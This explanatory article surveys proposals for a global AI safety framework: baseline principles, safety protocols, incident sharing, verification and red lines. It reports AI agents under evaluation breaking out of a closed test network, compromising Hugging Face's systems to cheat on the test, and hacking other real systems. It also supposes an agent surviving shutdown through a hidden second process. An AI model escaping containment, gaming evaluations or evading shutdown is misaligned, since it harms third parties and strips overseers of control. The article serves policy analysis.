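# What a global AI safety framework would have to do: common principles, standard safety protocols and shared information about risks

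## What is a global AI safety framework, and why do people want one?

A global AI safety framework is a set of principles, standards and institutions for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) that most countries accept, whether or not a treaty creates it. AI safety here means preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm that people do with them and harm that results when a system acts against its developers' intentions. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many versions, but as of early December 2026 no binding worldwide agreement on AI safety exists. Instead, there are regional laws, voluntary pledges, a series of summits and a new scientific panel at the United Nations (UN).

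Most proposals concentrate on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The same model can write software, explain a blood test and draft a contract, so nobody can list in advance everything it might help someone do. Training one takes so much computing power and money that few organisations try. The best-known developers are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) and Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai), though some of the work happens elsewhere, such as at Google's AI laboratory, which has its headquarters in London. Common rules would have to bind only a small number of companies, which helps, but most of those companies answer to one of two rival governments, and other countries have to live with what those governments decide.

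### The Hugging Face incident

Developers increasingly offer their models as AI agents. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) defines agents as software that can perform tasks independently on a user's behalf, while a chatbot responds to questions or instructions. Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. In mid-2026, OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could hack, inside a test environment that was supposed to have no internet connection.

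Between May and July, the agents got past the network restrictions and exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which drew on both companies' disclosures and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to OpenAI, the models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*).

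Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July, and the software developer Simon Willison points out that it did not yet know which model was behind it. By 21 July OpenAI had said publicly that the models were its own. Hugging Face found that an agent had gained administrator control over parts of its internal systems but saw no sign that anyone had altered the public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

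In a technical report published in late August, OpenAI disclosed that it had seen models leaving their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the breach, that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

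People disagree about what kind of failure this was. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of human control or give a probability for one. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and pushed aside a remedy that already works, which is holding companies liable.

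The critics have good evidence about the immediate cause, since OpenAI saw the warning signs and carried on. The panel partly agrees with them. It named neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but argued that the deeper worry is training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The argument for a common framework does not depend on who is right, because liability requires a court with power over the company, and the authority of courts, like that of safety regulators, mostly ends at national borders.

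### Why one country's rules are not enough

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States, so American law could in principle have handled the whole affair. American law alone could not have handled a case that came to light two months later. On 23 September 2026, the Australian prime minister disclosed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Australia can make such an intrusion a crime, but it has much less say over how a company in California contains its agents before one gets out.

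Models can also cross borders as files. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for free download, and nobody can recall the copies afterward. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that users can sometimes remove the safeguards from such models, and that common estimates in July put them three to six months behind closed models of the kind that carried out the attack. If that gap holds, an ability that one closely watched company has today could be available for download within six months from a developer in another country. A ban on publishing weights in one country would not prevent this.

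Openness also has real benefits, as the same incident showed. Hugging Face, a New York company, used a downloadable model from Beijing-based Z.ai to reconstruct the attack by American models. It ran the model on its own machines and rebuilt a timeline of around 17,600 logged events without sending stolen credentials to anyone outside the company. That same month, dozens of AI companies signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. A framework that treated every copy of a model crossing a border as a danger would quickly lose allies.

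In ordinary use, people reach most frontier models over the internet, often from a country other than the one where the developer is based. National law has more power over this use than people who make the cross-border argument sometimes admit, because a government can set conditions for access to its market. The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, note that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face events to European regulators as well as to the public. They consider the incident reportable under the Act but doubt that future ones always will be. Constantin raised a related doubt, that the European rules may not cover the model OpenAI blamed because the company used it only internally. A government's leverage also depends on the size of its market, so a country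 with a few million users has little.

Another reason to cooperate is to share information. The UN panel observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Even a country with excellent laws would have this problem. Hugging Face could describe its attacker but not name it, although another company could have. Anthropic and Meta spoke about their own cases only after the breach had become news.

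Some campaigners take these arguments too far. A biased hiring tool or an error-prone medical chatbot can do serious harm inside one country, and domestic law can deal with it. The argument that AI failures cross borders supports common minimum rules and shared warnings for the small class of systems whose failures do, but it does not establish that the world needs a treaty or a new agency.

### Functions, institutions and legal forms

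Much confusion about a global framework comes from treating its functions, institutions and legal form as a single choice. A function is a job somebody has to do, such as warning other countries about a dangerous incident. An institution is the body that does the job, which for incident warnings could be a UN agency, a network of national institutes or an industry association. A legal form is the kind of commitment behind the work. A treaty can oblige companies and governments to send warnings, or they can promise to do so in a voluntary pledge, and a technical standard can specify what a warning must contain. People who dislike the idea of a UN agency with inspectors sometimes reject the function too, although they might accept the same job from a different body on a voluntary basis.

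An opinion article on the legal news site Singapore Law Watch treats these choices separately. It proposes an international AI agency that would, among other practical jobs, support common testing standards and provide a trusted forum for information about frontier risks. The agency would not license every model, and it would not have to begin as a universal treaty body, since waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis". A coalition of willing states could start it, building on the existing network of AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that evaluate advanced models (some now use other names).

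*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) criticises a looser form of agreement, the accord between the White House and leading AI companies, because it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A pledge is quick to sign because it contains few commitments that anyone could check. Verification is the specialist term for checking by means other than a party's own word.

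A framework's legal form can also change over time. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Red lines are prohibitions on specific uses or behaviours of AI. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* summarises a possible path in which nations would draft the prohibitions, scientists would publish standards that allow verification, global forums would endorse them by the end of 2026, and a binding treaty would come last.

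The remaining vocabulary is easiest to learn from a single danger, an agent that gets out of a test.

- A *baseline principle* is a minimum rule of conduct that every participant accepts. Example: developers keep their agents under human control, during tests as well as after release.
- A *safety protocol* is a fixed procedure for testing, safeguarding, releasing or shutting down a model. Example: if an agent contacts any computer outside the test network, staff stop the run at once and cut the connection.
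- A *technical standard* is a published specification that lets different organisations do or measure something in the same way. Example: a common method for checking whether a test environment is really closed, so that a result from Seoul means the same thing in Paris.
- An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, though official definitions differ in detail. The Hugging Face breach is one.
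- A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Had OpenAI ended its evaluation in late May, before the agents reached anyone else's systems, the episode might have counted as a near miss.
- An *information clearinghouse* is a body or system that collects reports on risks, checks and classifies them, and passes them to those who need them. Example: an office that receives a report of the May escapes, removes the company's secrets and alerts other developers who run similar tests.

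No worldwide clearinghouse of this kind was in place to receive a report from OpenAI in May.

### From Bletchley to the General Assembly

Diplomacy on frontier AI is about three years old. In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that the risks of frontier AI are international. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), promised to publish safety frameworks and to say at what level of risk they would hold a model back. Later summits, in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, covered a wider agenda. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement in Paris.

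The UN's arrangements are more permanent. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members serving in a personal capacity, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments discuss the panel's findings. As UN India's *AI explained* stresses, the panel's role is scientific, not regulatory, so it cannot tell governments what to do.

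The UN panel released its preliminary report in July 2026. The panel warned that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and government policy, with no guarantee against catastrophic harm, according to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He argued that without common rules, each advance in AI leaves governments and the public with less influence over where it leads. By then, other venues were competing for the same work. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) describes the UN forum advancing while China pursued an alternative institutional structure.

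The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of 194 statements in September's General Debate, the yearly session in which countries address the General Assembly, mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The increase shows growing attention to AI, but it doesn't measure whether countries agree. The same week, France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, and the American and Chinese representatives took opposite positions on global governance.

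People outside government were impatient for action. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for coordination and asked for practical solutions to follow. The international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the technology companies' own warnings make urgent legal work necessary.

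None of this has produced a binding worldwide agreement. A headline in the Russian daily Kommersant on 11 November, *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), said that five years of AI safety negotiations had brought no progress. That is too harsh on the UN panel, which did not exist eighteen months ago, but it is a fair description of the law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but the treaty deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and most countries have not signed it. The United States and China reached a deal on AI incidents in September 2026, but it covers only those two countries, and the Center on International Cooperation calls it narrow.

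## What jobs would the framework have to do?

Published lists of the jobs for a global framework range from three to 25 items, mainly because some authors divide the work more finely than others. Nearly all include three core functions: common rules of conduct, standards that put the rules into practice, and a way to share information about the risks. The lists differ more on whether a framework must also check that its members comply, respond to emergencies, and help poorer countries to use and regulate AI.

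### What scholars have proposed

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues list eight functions that such institutions could perform. Four concern science and technology: doing safety research, building consensus on AI's opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety norms and standards, helping others to implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. The group, which included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also outlines four institutions that could divide the work.

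- A *Commission on Frontier AI* would establish a scientific position on risks and opportunities, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An *Advanced AI Governance Organization* would set standards and help countries apply them, and might later monitor compliance. The International Civil Aviation Organization is one precedent.
- A *Frontier AI Collaborative* would bring advanced AI to societies that lack it, through a public-private partnership like the vaccine alliance Gavi.
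- An *AI Safety Project* would give leading researchers computing power and access to models, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN.

The eight functions do not include incident reporting. The scheme relies on research and expert consensus to identify what can go wrong. The declarations of 2026, written after AI agents had broken into real systems, give incident reports a much larger role.

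The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four jobs: building scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, sharing AI's benefits, and promoting collective security. Collective security covers deterring and responding to destabilising uses of AI, as well as preparing for any threat to human existence from much more general systems. The paper argues that no single body could do all this and expects a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions with no central authority. Different countries could then take part in each job, so a small group could move ahead on one problem while the whole UN discussed another. The drawbacks are gaps, duplicated work, and governments taking each question to whichever body suits them. To limit these problems, the paper proposes that countries negotiate shared principles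 from the outset, which would matter more in a less centralised framework.

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new bodies and sorted them into seven models:

- scientific consensus-building
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
- coordination of policy and regulation
- enforcement of standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
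- joint research
- distribution of benefits or access.

The scientific model includes incident reporting. One of its proposals, by Mulgan and others, is for a Global AI Observatory that would keep a standardised incident database and a register of crucial AI systems.

Leone De Castris and Thomas (2024), in *The potential functions of an international institution for AI safety*, draw on existing safety bodies in neighbouring policy areas and the new national AI safety institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States. They group the possible functions under technical research and cooperation, safeguards and evaluations, and support for policymaking and governance. The gap they want to fill is narrower than Carnegie's. Bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had written ethical frameworks, but no international process existed for finding and assessing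 harmful capabilities. Leone De Castris and Thomas treat the functions as modules and say that a new international body is only one way to provide them.

### What recent proposals and declarations contain

The longest list is in an appendix to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which sets out 25 mechanisms, from shared testing tools to development funds, and matches each to experience in another field. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. The Beijing-based conference released the report at its Wuzhen Summit on 8 November 2025 (China Daily, 2025). For emergencies, the report proposes that countries agree in advance how to suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze financial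 flows. It favours running the system through a UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, to which international conventions could gradually add binding duties. The appendix does not rank the mechanisms, so it is more useful for seeing the options than for deciding which to set up first.

In September 2026 a group of heads of government signed a shorter statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the office of Finland's president put online on 21 September. The Call begins with the principle that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and then makes three requests.

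- *Companies* should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
- *Governments and regional organisations* should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- *UN member states* should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government must take agreed extra measures.

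The original signatories were the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later the count was 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

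Companies joined governments in the next text, which came out of a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the French presidency calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It contains three commitments.

- *A common framework for evaluation and risk management.* The signatories will support it with shared technical standards and tools, publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, and create a public repository for them.
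- *Responsibility and accountability.* Developers will disclose the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models, and will build in ways to shut down the operations they control, including during training and internal use.
- *Information sharing, reporting and early warning.* The signatories want rapid alert systems and a common way to classify incidents. Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

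The Dutch copy lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Other early counts differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives six countries and ten companies, with the Japanese developer Sakana AI as the tenth. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reports the same numbers in its account of the Canadian announcement, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, and adds that the text remains open to new signatories. Later signatures could explain the extra countries, but not why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took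 part in the discussions.

Only five countries appear on both the Call's original list and the Dutch list for Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The Call is also the stronger text. It would make testing mandatory, while developers in Paris promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". It raises the possibility of an institution with powers of verification, while the Paris agreement was to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Unlike the Call, however, the Declaration was signed by companies that build frontier models. Its shutdown commitment also covers models that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

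The table compares the lists by their main headings. "Science only" means a list covers shared research but not incident reports. "Partly" means it includes a related task or a hedged commitment. "Not listed" means no heading covers the function, though the source may discuss it elsewhere.

| List | Principles | Standards | Information sharing | Verification | Emergency response | Capacity building or benefit sharing |
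|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Science only | Possibly | Not listed | Yes |
| Carnegie Endowment | Yes | Yes | Science only | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Maas and Villalobos | Yes | Yes | Mainly science | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leone De Castris and Thomas | Not listed | Partly | Science only | Not listed | Not listed | Partly |
| World Internet Conference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
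| Call for Control | Yes | Yes | Yes | To be explored | To be explored | Yes |
| Paris Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Every list includes some form of capacity building or benefit sharing, even though it isn't a safety measure in itself. One reason is that a country without trained evaluators can't apply a testing standard or make much use of a technical warning. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to advanced AI could also give countries a reason to join a system of rules. The World Internet Conference complains that developing countries unfairly bear heavy compliance burdens without real influence over the decisions. However, sharing can work against safety, because a model that helps a country's chemists develop medicines may also help someone make a poison.

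### How the three core functions depend on each other

The shutdown commitment in the Paris Declaration is a convenient example because it is simple to state but hard to carry out. In a working framework, it would go through four steps.

1. *A principle defines the harm.* People must be able to stop an AI system. A model that keeps running after its operators order it to stop has therefore failed, even if it does nothing dangerous in the meantime.
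2. *A protocol makes the failure measurable.* Its authors have to decide who may order a shutdown, how many minutes the staff have, whether copies on rented servers count, and how often the company must rehearse.
3. *Reports show where the protocol fails.* Suppose that a company passes every rehearsal, and then an agent survives a real shutdown because it had started a second process on a machine nobody had listed. The company reports this, and other developers check their own systems.
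4. *The authors revise the protocol.* They now require an inventory of every machine that an agent can reach. Later reports show whether the change helped.

Reports can also prompt the signatories to revisit the principle. If several companies describe harm that no existing rule covers, the signatories have grounds to add one.

Without an agreed principle for what to report, countries could not meaningfully combine their reports. One country might record every case in which an agent contacts an outside computer, while its neighbour records only those in which somebody loses data or money. A joint total would then reflect how each country records incidents more than how much danger there is. The Paris signatories recognised this problem when they called for a common classification of incidents. The World Internet Conference proposes agreed risk categories and points to the scale that the International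 Atomic Energy Agency uses to rate nuclear events.

Without a standard protocol, nobody can show that a signatory has broken the principle. The reports also lose much of their value. If an agent escapes from a test and there was no written procedure, readers can't tell whether the staff ignored the procedure or followed a bad one. They need to know because the remedy could be either discipline or a better procedure, depending on which happened.

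If a framework had principles and protocols but no reports, its tests would continue to cover only the dangers its drafters first imagined. For example, other developers running similar tests could not learn from the failure of OpenAI's network restrictions until the Hugging Face breach became public.

Parts of the framework should be quick to revise. The World Internet Conference observes that international negotiations usually take years, while AI systems change monthly or even weekly, so it recommends regular reviews of safety standards. It would be sensible to keep the principles short and stable, so that governments rarely have to renegotiate them, and to leave numbers, deadlines and test methods to protocols that technical bodies can change quickly.

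The cycle depends on learning from failures, so it works only if the early ones are small enough to survive and study. Better reporting can't fix that weakness. For a danger such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, waiting for the first report would be reckless. This is a good argument for the research and expert assessment that make up so much of the scholarly lists, because they give people writing protocols something to work from before anything has gone wrong.

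### The dispute over verification

The Paris Declaration drew criticism within a day. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that it lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared risk limits. A developer could keep every promise in the text and still release a model that another signatory considered too dangerous. The World Internet Conference complains more broadly that AI safety commitments are hard to supervise because there are no effective means of verification and oversight. It wants regular public assessments of whether countries keep their commitments, and binding ways to settle disputes.

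The Carnegie Endowment expects treaties to be impossible on many AI questions in the short and medium term, so it expects progress to start with nonbinding agreements and declarations of principle, which international organisations could gradually build into their work. Maas and Villalobos make a similar case for informal norms when negotiations over a regulatory body stall or fail. Such norms are vaguer than law and harder to enforce, but governments and companies sometimes adopt them.

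Part of this disagreement is about why developers take risks. Ho and colleagues matched their eight functions to different problems. For making AI development and use safe, they marked standards and help with implementation as useful, and compliance monitoring only as "maybe". For managing rivalry between states, they marked monitoring as useful but not standards. A developer that doesn't know how to contain an agent will welcome a good standard, but a government that fears falling behind may ignore the same standard unless it can see that its rivals comply.

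The Hugging Face breach fits both accounts. A better protocol might have closed the gap in the test network, but it is less clear that it would have stopped OpenAI from continuing the evaluation after seeing the warning signs. Continuing was a decision, and someone with the authority to overrule it would have had to know about it.

It makes sense to start with the three core functions, since nobody can verify compliance with a rule that has no measurable content. But some functions can wait longer for verification than others. Outsiders may notice missing results when a company skips a standard test, but they cannot tell an unreported incident from no incident at all. Companies that report honestly then look more dangerous than those that don't, which gives every company a reason to report less. Incident reporting therefore needs some outside check from the start, even if inspections and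 other verification come years later. The whistleblower channels in the Paris Declaration could provide one, because they would let employees disclose what their employer has left out.

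## Which baseline principles could all countries accept?

Almost every government has endorsed some general principles for AI, including fairness, transparency and human oversight. These endorsements commit governments to little, because the most widely accepted texts are voluntary and let each country decide what the words require. A rule that constrained everyone would probably have to be much narrower. The best candidates so far are bans on using AI to make biological weapons and on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons, though both need more detail than rival governments have put in writing.

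### Three existing texts

The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and updated them in May 2024. Five principles apply to anyone who builds or runs AI systems: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The update added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. By then, 47 parties had signed up to the principles, including the European Union and non-members such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. China had not, but it belongs to the G20 group of large economies, which in June 2019 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. Neither set of principles is legally binding. The OECD's version has no explicit exemption for national security, but governments have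 little need for one because they face no penalty for ignoring the principles.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has the widest support. All 193 countries that then belonged to UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021, including China. It is more specific than the OECD's text in places. It rules out using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour), and as a rule it reserves life-and-death decisions for humans. But it is also voluntary, and members only have to report periodically on what they have done. The United States was not a member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026.

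The Council of Europe's text is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves the detailed rules for later. Its principles include human dignity, oversight, accountability and reliability. Parties would have to assess the risks AI poses to human rights, offer remedies to people whose rights it violates, and consider whether to ban some uses.

Signing a treaty shows that a country intends to join, but only ratification binds it. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but only one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The treaty takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from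 Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

The treaty has broad exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. It also mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is debatable whether the research exemption would have covered OpenAI's evaluation before its agents reached Hugging Face.

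Under the treaty, each government also chooses how to treat private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. In declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway commits to applying the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, and the EU says it will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine chose the looser option of taking "other appropriate measures".

### Agreement on words

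In the late 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of sets of AI principles. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared the principles in 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The guidelines also differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out.

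*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) grouped the contents of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. Every document dealt with fairness. Human control of technology appeared in 69%, tied for last among the eight themes, although political leaders now put it first.

Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries for *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), the largest of these comparisons. Transparency was again the most common principle, at 82.5%, followed by reliability and safety (78%), fairness (75.5%), privacy (68.5%) and accountability (67%). The three teams defined their categories differently, so small differences between their percentages mean little. But the same few principles were the most common in all three comparisons, even though this sample was more than twice the size of the first.

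These numbers are weaker evidence of consensus than they seem. The samples contain many documents from North America and Europe and few from Africa or South America. Many of the guidelines also came from companies and associations, which can't make commitments for governments. And the counts include every document that uses a word, even when their writers mean different things by it. One developer could claim to be transparent because it labels its chatbot as a machine, another because it publishes test results, and a third because anyone can download its weights. All three would count towards transparency, but a government worried about misuse might welcome the first two practices and want to forbid the third.

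### Can countries agree on a rule but not on the reasons?

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt was pessimistic about the early AI ethics guidelines. Many of them resembled the principles of medical ethics, which do influence how doctors behave, but he argued that medicine has supports that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of improving patients' health and owe patients a duty of care. They have long-established professional norms and tested ways of applying principles to cases, and a doctor who violates those norms can lose the right to practise. A software developer has obligations to an employer and its shareholders, and usually has no licence to lose. He thought that without such supports, agreement on high-level principles could hide deep political and moral disagreement until somebody had to make a decision.

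The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took a more hopeful view of partial agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges and legislators often agree on a result while holding incompatible theories of why it is right. Sunstein considered this a strength, because people who had to settle their deepest differences first might never decide anything. The drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known case. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

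Stix and Maas applied this idea in *Bridging the gap* (2021) to two groups of AI researchers, one concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and the other with the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. They argued that the groups could support many of the same policies despite disagreeing about what mattered most.

Sunstein's argument answers Mittelstadt well only where the rule is concrete. Sunstein also recognised that people can accept an abstract principle and disagree about what it requires in a given case, and most AI guidelines have produced that kind of agreement. Suppose governments instead agreed that developers must stop their models from giving step-by-step help with making a dangerous pathogen. One government might want the rule to protect its citizens and another to protect its hold on power, but the difference doesn't matter as long as both enforce it.

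Stix and Maas applied the idea to researchers, who have little to gain by secretly breaking an agreement with each other, so extending it to rival governments is a bigger step. Governments' reasons for supporting a rule can also matter again when one of them asks for an exception. A government that supports the pathogen rule only because it fears terrorists may want to exempt its own military laboratories, while one that fears an arms race would consider that exemption the main danger.

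### The case for a few red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. The nonprofits CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI organised it, and its signatories included ten Nobel laureates. The call left the choice of red lines to governments but suggested several. Some would forbid people to use AI for purposes such as mass surveillance or designing biological weapons. Others would forbid certain behaviour by the AI systems themselves, such as copying themselves without permission. With less than four weeks until the deadline, no binding worldwide red line exists.

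Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar case to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. He asked it to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). This was the first of three areas for cooperation in his speech. The others were systems that let states assess frontier models and verify commitments, and common testing standards with a way to notify countries of serious incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*). The US representative, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). A narrow ban might survive that objection, because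 countries could agree to it without creating a new body.

A red line is useful only if people can tell what it forbids, someone could detect a breach, and governments that distrust each other would accept it. The table applies these three tests to five of the proposed lines.

| Proposed line | Is it specific? | Could others observe a breach? | Would rivals accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of AI to make biological weapons | The use is clear, but what a model may explain is not | In a hosted model, often; in a downloaded copy, rarely | Probably |
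| No AI decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Not without access to command systems | The US and Chinese presidents did in 2024 |
| No AI system copying itself without human approval | Yes, once someone defines a copy | In tests and server records | Untried between governments |
| No lethal autonomous weapons | No, because definitions conflict | Hardly, since a software setting can change how a weapon works | Not so far |
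| No mass surveillance with AI | No | Partly | In a voluntary text |

A rule against using AI to help make biological weapons has the best chance of acceptance. An international convention has banned the weapons since 1975, and the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. But since making the weapons is already illegal, a ban specific to AI adds something only if it puts duties on developers. Someone then has to decide what a model must refuse, which is hard because much of what vaccine researchers ask falls between a textbook explanation of how a virus infects a cell and detailed advice on growing a dangerous one.

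Enforcement would be harder still for downloadable models, whose safeguards users can sometimes remove. A strict version of the ban might therefore forbid developers to publish the weights of any model that is capable enough in biology. At the same Security Council meeting, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called for more use of open-source AI, so even the briefers might not have agreed on that version. Amodei also has a commercial interest in a testing requirement. Stanciuc reports him as saying that Anthropic already tests every model for dangerous biological abilities, so the requirement would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a company that has never tested for them.

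The principle that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons already has some support. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted by Renshaw and Hunnicutt in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The statement covers only one decision, and neither government had much reason to want a machine to make it. However, outsiders cannot check what happens inside a nuclear command system, and a false warning of attack from an AI could in practice determine the decision even if a human gave the order.

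A ban on self-copying would address loss of control more directly, and it has some support on both sides of the rivalry. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The limit on self-improvement has become hard to apply. Amodei told the Security Council that AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, so a strict reading could forbid ordinary work at a leading laboratory. Under a loose reading, a manager's general permission would be enough, so the rule would prevent very little.

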